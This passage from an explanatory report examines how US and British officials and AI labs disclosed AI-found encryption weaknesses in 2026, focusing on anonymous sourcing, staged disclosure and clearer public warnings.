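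A short period of secrecy worked well for HAWK. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, according to its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. This was easy because nobody depended on HAWK yet. The November lattice papers were just as harmless in practice, but keeping them secret for two weeks still did damage because rumours spread. The mathematician Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, complained that everyone who kept the result secret had "caused unnecessary panic". There is little reason to keep a weakness secret if it can't hurt anyone soon.

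The unpublished encryption weaknesses fit none of the three approaches well. Immediate publication would expose everyone who can't switch in time, and 90 days is far too short because switching takes years. But indefinite secrecy would work only if no other lab found what two have already come close to finding. The labs and the government could instead publish in stages. They could start by naming the affected methods, so that organisations know what to replace first, then reveal roughly what an attack costs, and publish the mathematics only when few important systems still use those methods.

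Officials have not named a cryptographic method, perhaps because doing so would tell other attackers where to look. But attackers are already looking at RSA and elliptic curves, so naming the method would help them less than it would help a hospital trying to decide what to replace.

Any decision to keep a flaw secret also needs an early review date. The charter's yearly review made sense when a secret flaw had roughly a one in twenty chance of coming out within a year. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task a model can complete would grow almost sixfold in a year. A flaw that only the best unreleased model could find at one review might be within reach of a free model by the next.

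## Why do officials speak without being named, and what does it cost?

American officials have answered some of journalists' questions about weaknesses the government keeps secret, on condition of anonymity. Officials set the same condition when they launched Gold Eagle, even though it was not secret.

### The ground rules

A journalist and an official normally agree in advance on how the journalist may use what the official says. American newsrooms have four terms for these agreements.

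| Term | What the journalist may publish | How a remark about Gold Eagle might appear |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The words, with the speaker's name | "Sean Cairncross said" |
| On background | The words, with an agreed description in place of the name | "A senior White House official said" |
| Deep background | The facts, with no hint of who supplied them | As a plain statement by the newspaper |
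| Off the record | Nothing | Not at all, unless someone else confirms it |

People use these terms loosely, so careful reporters spell out what they are agreeing to. Readers also learn more when the description of the source is specific. "A senior White House official" at least shows them where the speaker works, while "a US official" could work at any federal agency.

An unnamed official may or may not have permission to speak. In a background briefing, the press office invites the reporters, picks the speaker and sets the rule. In a leak, an insider passes on information without permission and risks being fired or, if the information is classified, going to prison. Anonymity protects the leaker from the government, but in a background briefing it only keeps the speaker's name from the public, since the government already knows it.

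Leaks can reveal information that press offices would not volunteer. In October 2024 about 40 researchers tested AI systems in an exercise organised by the US standards agency, NIST, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people told WIRED anonymously that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant instead blamed opposition to diversity policies. Readers learned that the report existed but could not judge which explanation was right.

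The news that the NSA had asked labs to pause their cryptography research also looks like a leak, since neither the agency nor the labs had announced the request. *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish summary of Axios' later account, adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more extensively than the public knew and has sometimes slowed their development. If that is right, insiders revealed an important fact about the government's power over AI companies. But the NSA could also have authorised the story to get credit for its caution.

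Leaking has become riskier. In July 2026 the government subpoenaed three New York Times reporters to testify about their sources for articles on the president's new aircraft, then withdrew the subpoenas after admitting legal errors, according to Boston 25 News' *The Latest*. MEAWW's *Trump White House pushes sweeping anti-leak NDAs targeting federal workers’ media contacts* describes draft rules that would require former federal workers to get written permission before discussing non-public information with reporters. Neither measure is about AI, but both could frighten people who know about AI programmes. If fewer insiders leak, a larger share of unnamed remarks will come from officials delivering the government's own message.

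### What newsrooms allow

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies thousands of outlets, lets its reporters use unnamed sources only for information, not for opinion or speculation. The information must be vital to the story and unavailable any other way, and the source must be in a position to know it directly. A manager must know who the source is and approve the material. The story must explain why the source wanted anonymity. AP tells reporters to object when an official wants to brief a group on background and to press for an on-the-record briefing.

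The New York Times's policy is to use unnamed sources only for news that it considers credible and cannot report any other way. At least one editor has to know who the source is, and a senior editor has to approve a story whose main news depends on unnamed sources. In 2016 its editors told reporters that they should rarely quote unnamed sources directly. Reuters wants its unnamed sources to have direct knowledge or to speak for an authority that has it. Its reporters need a supervisor's approval for a story that rests on a single unnamed source.

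These rules govern what a newsroom publishes, but the government sets the terms of its briefings. A reporter who refuses those terms misses the news, and competitors who accept them publish it. A newsroom acting alone therefore has little power to change the practice.

### The Gold Eagle call of 14 July

The White House launched Gold Eagle with a written statement and a press call. The statement quotes four officials by name: Scott Bessent, Pete Hegseth, Sean Cairncross and Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security. All four credit Trump or his administration, and none explains how a reported flaw would be repaired.

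Most of the practical detail came on the call. Cairncross spoke there under his own name about the platform that would receive reports. A "senior White House official" supplied several other facts that the written statement left out:

- closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help to search for flaws
- engineers from government and industry would help to repair them
- the system for sending out details without leaks was unfinished
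- the whole effort depended on the 2015 information-sharing act.

The Record, CyberScoop and Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* all quoted the official without explaining the anonymity. The official faced no obvious danger, since Cairncross spoke by name on the same call. Press offices often put opening remarks on the record and questions on background, which may be what happened here.

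Officials may also have stayed anonymous to avoid awkward questions about the government's new reliance on Anthropic's model, Mythos. A month earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw the model's newest version. Hegseth, who praises "top American innovators" in the launch statement, had designated the company a supply chain risk.

Reports of the call differ on who said what. CyberScoop credited praise for open-source software to an unnamed official, while Cybersecurity Dive attributed much the same point to Cairncross. Two people may have said similar things, or the two newsrooms may have understood the ground rules differently. The Record and CyberScoop also misnamed the reporting platform, VINCE, as "VINTS". Cairncross had described the platform on the record, so anonymity did not cause that mistake, but a written description would have prevented it.

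The White House also declined to name the companies taking part, calling them only "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies", according to Gold's CNN report. Anthropic identified itself. Keeping the list private might protect the companies on it from hackers. But a company deciding whether to join could not ask the unnamed members how the government handled their data. Two weeks later, the law firm K&L Gates noted that the administration had not published guidance on how to take part, what would keep submissions confidential or how officials would set priorities.

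Named sources later confirmed some of what the official said. Industry groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle depended on the 2015 act, and CISA described the sorting software in August. The promise of engineers matters most to overworked maintainers, but it has the least support because the launch statement doesn't mention the engineers.

### The other discovery, 2 December

When the NSA warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption, it did not say whether it meant the lattice papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier. A US official told The Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, but would not say which companies had reported the weaknesses. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, the Journal's article as carried by Hindustan Times, gives no reason for the official's anonymity. Anthropic and OpenAI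 did not reply to the Journal, Google had no immediate comment, and the agencies did not answer Reuters.

The American official was right, and that one sentence could have ended much of the week's confusion, but apparently few people heard it or were willing to rely on it. The next day Martin still wrote that the NSA had left the connection unclear, and treated the matter as settled only after Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC gave the same information under his own name and job title.

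On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in writing that the government's announcement had referred to the weaknesses they had found, which they said were unrelated to the lattice papers. The public had waited one day to hear from a named official, who was from another country, and three days for a document from the companies that made the discoveries.

Readers can't easily tell whether the Journal's source had permission to talk. If not, the official helped readers at some personal risk and had good reason to stay anonymous. If the government had authorised the remark, it could have included it in the NSA's announcement.

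The Journal also quoted outsiders by name. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, said such a statement was "not business as usual". Joseph Hall of the company Quantum Secure Encryption thought the government was not saying encryption was broken. Both were interpreting a discovery they had presumably not seen, while an official who apparently knew something about it spoke anonymously.

### The reassurance of 5 December

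On the day of the labs' joint statement, a US official told Axios that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food. "The world is not ending," the official said (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

The remark about food was less odd than it sounds. IBTimes UK's *Ex-Trump Official Miles Taylor Warns US Is 'Never Less Prepared'* describes an alarming essay by Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, that had repeated unverified claims that technology executives were buying remote land and storing food. A blunt denial probably reaches a worried reader better than a paragraph about post-quantum standards.

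But the official added almost no facts. Whitehouse had said two days earlier that people should not worry about their bank accounts, and the labs ruled out an immediate threat to the public that same day. The only new claim Caputo and colleagues report from the official is that cooperation between companies and the government makes terrible scenarios even less likely, which no document could confirm. The claim is an argument for the administration's voluntary approach to AI companies. It also implies that terrible scenarios have some probability, but the official did not give one.

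Axios gave no reason for the anonymity here either. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued a written statement the same day, so the government was willing to speak by name. The passages that Caputo and colleagues quote from it are about responsible companies, cooperation and American leadership, and none addresses whether ordinary people should worry. Axios, which follows its own rules, put the unnamed official's quote in a headline. AP's rules would probably have kept it out of a story, since it was mostly opinion and the facts in it were available from named sources.

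### What officials gain

Officials may not reveal classified information without authorization, even when they speak anonymously. Classification, the most obvious reason for anonymity, therefore explains less than it seems to.

Anonymity helps an agency in court. Under US law, an agency that refuses a Freedom of Information Act request can lose its right to refuse if the government has already officially disclosed the information. Under the test a federal appeals court set out in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* in 1990, the earlier disclosure must be as specific as the information requested, match it, and have been made through an official and documented statement. A remark by an unnamed official normally fails the last requirement. If a named NSA official confirmed that the discoveries affected elliptic curves, someone could sue for records that identify the method, and the agency could no longer claim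 that the method's identity was secret. If the official was unnamed, the agency could still refuse to confirm anything.

This is an advantage for an agency that has secrets to protect. It may also partly explain why Britain found it easier to put a named official in front of journalists, since the NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which British freedom of information law does not cover. But the NSA benefits because nobody can hold the government to the remark, and that also makes the remark of little use to everyone else.

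Officials may also worry about markets. Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared in the days around the warnings, and a remark can influence investors more when a senior official's name is attached. However, investors were reacting largely to uncertainty, and unnamed remarks did little to reduce it. A background remark to one newspaper also reaches that newspaper's readers first. If officials want to treat investors fairly, they should publish the clarification to everyone at once.

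A better reason for anonymity is that people speak more freely when a clumsy sentence can't end their careers. The official on the Gold Eagle call admitted that part of the system was unfinished and that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the 2015 act expire. The written statement contains no such admissions. In it, Mullin praises "unprecedented coordination" and Cairncross talks of "cementing American AI dominance". Still, neither admission was very embarrassing, and the White House could have let Cairncross make both under his own name.

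Control of the message is the explanation that best fits all three cases, though this is an inference, because none of the articles gives the officials' reasons. When officials go unnamed, a press office can abandon a remark that turns out to be wrong, keep cabinet members in the headlines, and stop a well-informed specialist from becoming someone reporters call directly.

### What everyone else loses

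If the team of engineers promised in July turns out to be six people, reporters cannot publicly ask the official what happened, because their readers don't know who it was. A congressional committee cannot call the official to a hearing, and the White House can say that reporters misunderstood. Cairncross was named when he spoke on the same call. He has since lost his job, but lawmakers can still quote him to his successor and ask whether the office stands by what he said.

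Contradictions also last longer when officials aren't named. On 2 December the NSA put its name to two assessments of the same discoveries, one alarming and one calm. If the Journal's source had been a named official, reporters could have asked that person to reconcile them. Instead, ITPro's readers had to rely on Steve Povolny, an outside security executive working from the same public statements as everyone else.

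Businesses have a more practical problem. A security manager who wants to replace old equipment has to persuade a finance director, and an agency's written advice can help even if no individual has signed it. The NSA's advisory was specific. It told operators to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix immediately, CBS News reported. But it was addressed to people who run national security systems, and a hospital manager who read it on 2 December might reasonably have taken it for another reminder about quantum computers or a reaction to Anthropic's lattice papers. The best evidence that something new had happened was one sentence from an unnamed official in a newspaper, and few finance directors would approve spending because of that.

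Companies had already ignored clearer warnings. ITPro cites a report that only 27% of them were on track to have the necessary protection in time. With so many behind schedule, it is too early to tell whether the way officials handled the December warnings mattered.

An unattributed reassurance is also hard to use. A bank whose customers are asking about their savings can quote Whitehouse on its website, but a reassurance from "a US official" would look strange there.

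### How readers treat unnamed sources

Experiments mostly suggest that unnamed sources make a story less believable. Sternadori and Thorson found this effect in *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories* (2009), and Pjesivac and Rui found it among both American and Chinese readers in *Anonymous sources hurt credibility of news stories across cultures* (2014). Smith was less certain about the effect in *Impact of Unnamed Sources on Credibility Not Certain* (2007).

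An older experiment gives a sense of how large such effects can be, although it compared trusted sources with distrusted ones and did not test anonymity. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on nuclear submarines, for instance, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The share of students whose opinions moved towards the article, minus the share whose opinions moved away, was about 23 percentage points for trusted sources and 7 for distrusted ones.

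Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. The students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source, so the trusted articles had lost influence and the distrusted ones had gained some. Later research found that this happens only under certain conditions, such as when people learn the source after reading the message.

If unnamed officials affect people as the less trusted sources did, a true warning from one will persuade few people when they need to act. A false rumour could grow more convincing as people forget where they heard it. That is some reason to correct rumours such as the one about RSA quickly, and under a name people trust.

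In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten American adults accepted that journalists may sometimes use unnamed sources, but most of that group wanted them to do so only in special cases. Many readers would probably count an unauthorised disclosure about a suppressed report as a special case, but it is less clear that they would count a routine press call as one.

None of this research tested security warnings, and a reader who finds a story slightly less credible may still install a patch. A more useful experiment would give several hundred security managers the same warning, attributed to an unnamed official, a named official or a signed document, and ask each manager how much money they would request and how soon.

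### Better ways to say less

Britain's approach in December is the easiest to copy. The day after the American warning, the NCSC published a statement in which its chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations with valuable data, critical systems or complicated networks to finish their most important work by 1 January 2031. He also listed things to do immediately, such as adopting recommended settings for web encryption and asking cloud providers about their plans. A manager can put both in a budget request. Whitehouse, the agency's technical chief, took the journalists' questions.

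A named spokesperson can reveal information by answering some questions and refusing others. If an official denies that RSA is affected and then declines to comment on elliptic curves, listeners can infer that elliptic curves are affected. The safe course is to refuse all such questions, as Whitehouse did when he would not identify any algorithm. He also referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, because the secret was not Britain's to share. The United States would need its own spokesperson, preferably a senior technical official whose name is already public, so that the role exposes nobody new to foreign spies.

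A signed statement could be more exact than anything a spokesperson says on a call. American intelligence analysts already follow a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, that links phrases to ranges of probability, so that "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. They separately state their confidence in the judgement, based on the quality of their evidence. The joint statement of 2 December gave a "current assessment" without a probability or a level of confidence.

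Vague words cause misunderstandings. In 1951, American analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The phrase "not an immediate and widespread threat" is at least as open to interpretation.

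Officials could instead have written something like this: "We judge it very unlikely that criminals will be able to use these weaknesses before 2030. Our confidence is moderate, because only a few specialists have reviewed the findings." A hospital could plan around that statement, which identifies no method and gives attackers little help. Officials may resist giving a number because it could later embarrass them, but that risk would also give readers a reason to take it seriously.

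Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM and other independent experts in the Cryptography Incident Review Group put their names to a preliminary assessment of Anthropic's lattice papers, and he gave ITPro a figure that other cryptographers could check. Outsiders cannot check a judgement about secret weaknesses this way, but a few cryptographers with security clearances could examine the weaknesses and publish only their conclusion. That would be much better evidence than a remark from an unnamed official.

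A dated promise would help with the details that have to stay secret for now. Google's security research team, Project Zero, began a similar trial for ordinary software in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when its 90-day deadline expires, but gives no technical details. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, but haven't said for how long. They and the government could promise that by 30 June 2027, when the labs expect to have moved their own systems, they will either name the affected encryption or explain publicly why they still can't.

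The labs could make such a promise easier to check by writing a full account now and publishing its hash, as Anthropic does for software flaws. They should first add a long random string to the text, so that nobody can work out what it says by testing guesses against the hash. When the labs release the account, anyone could confirm that they hadn't rewritten it in hindsight. The risk is that the release date arrives while many organisations are still exposed. Officials could then postpone it, but they would have to do so publicly.

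Some briefings will stay on background regardless, but they could still be more informative. The White House has published transcripts of background calls, and a transcript of the July call would have shown, with almost no effort, which remarks were Cairncross's and how to spell VINCE. Newsrooms could also agree to ask for a reason each time and print it, or report that the government refused to give one. Press offices that simply prefer anonymity would then have to say so, while officials who fear prosecution could easily explain why they need it.
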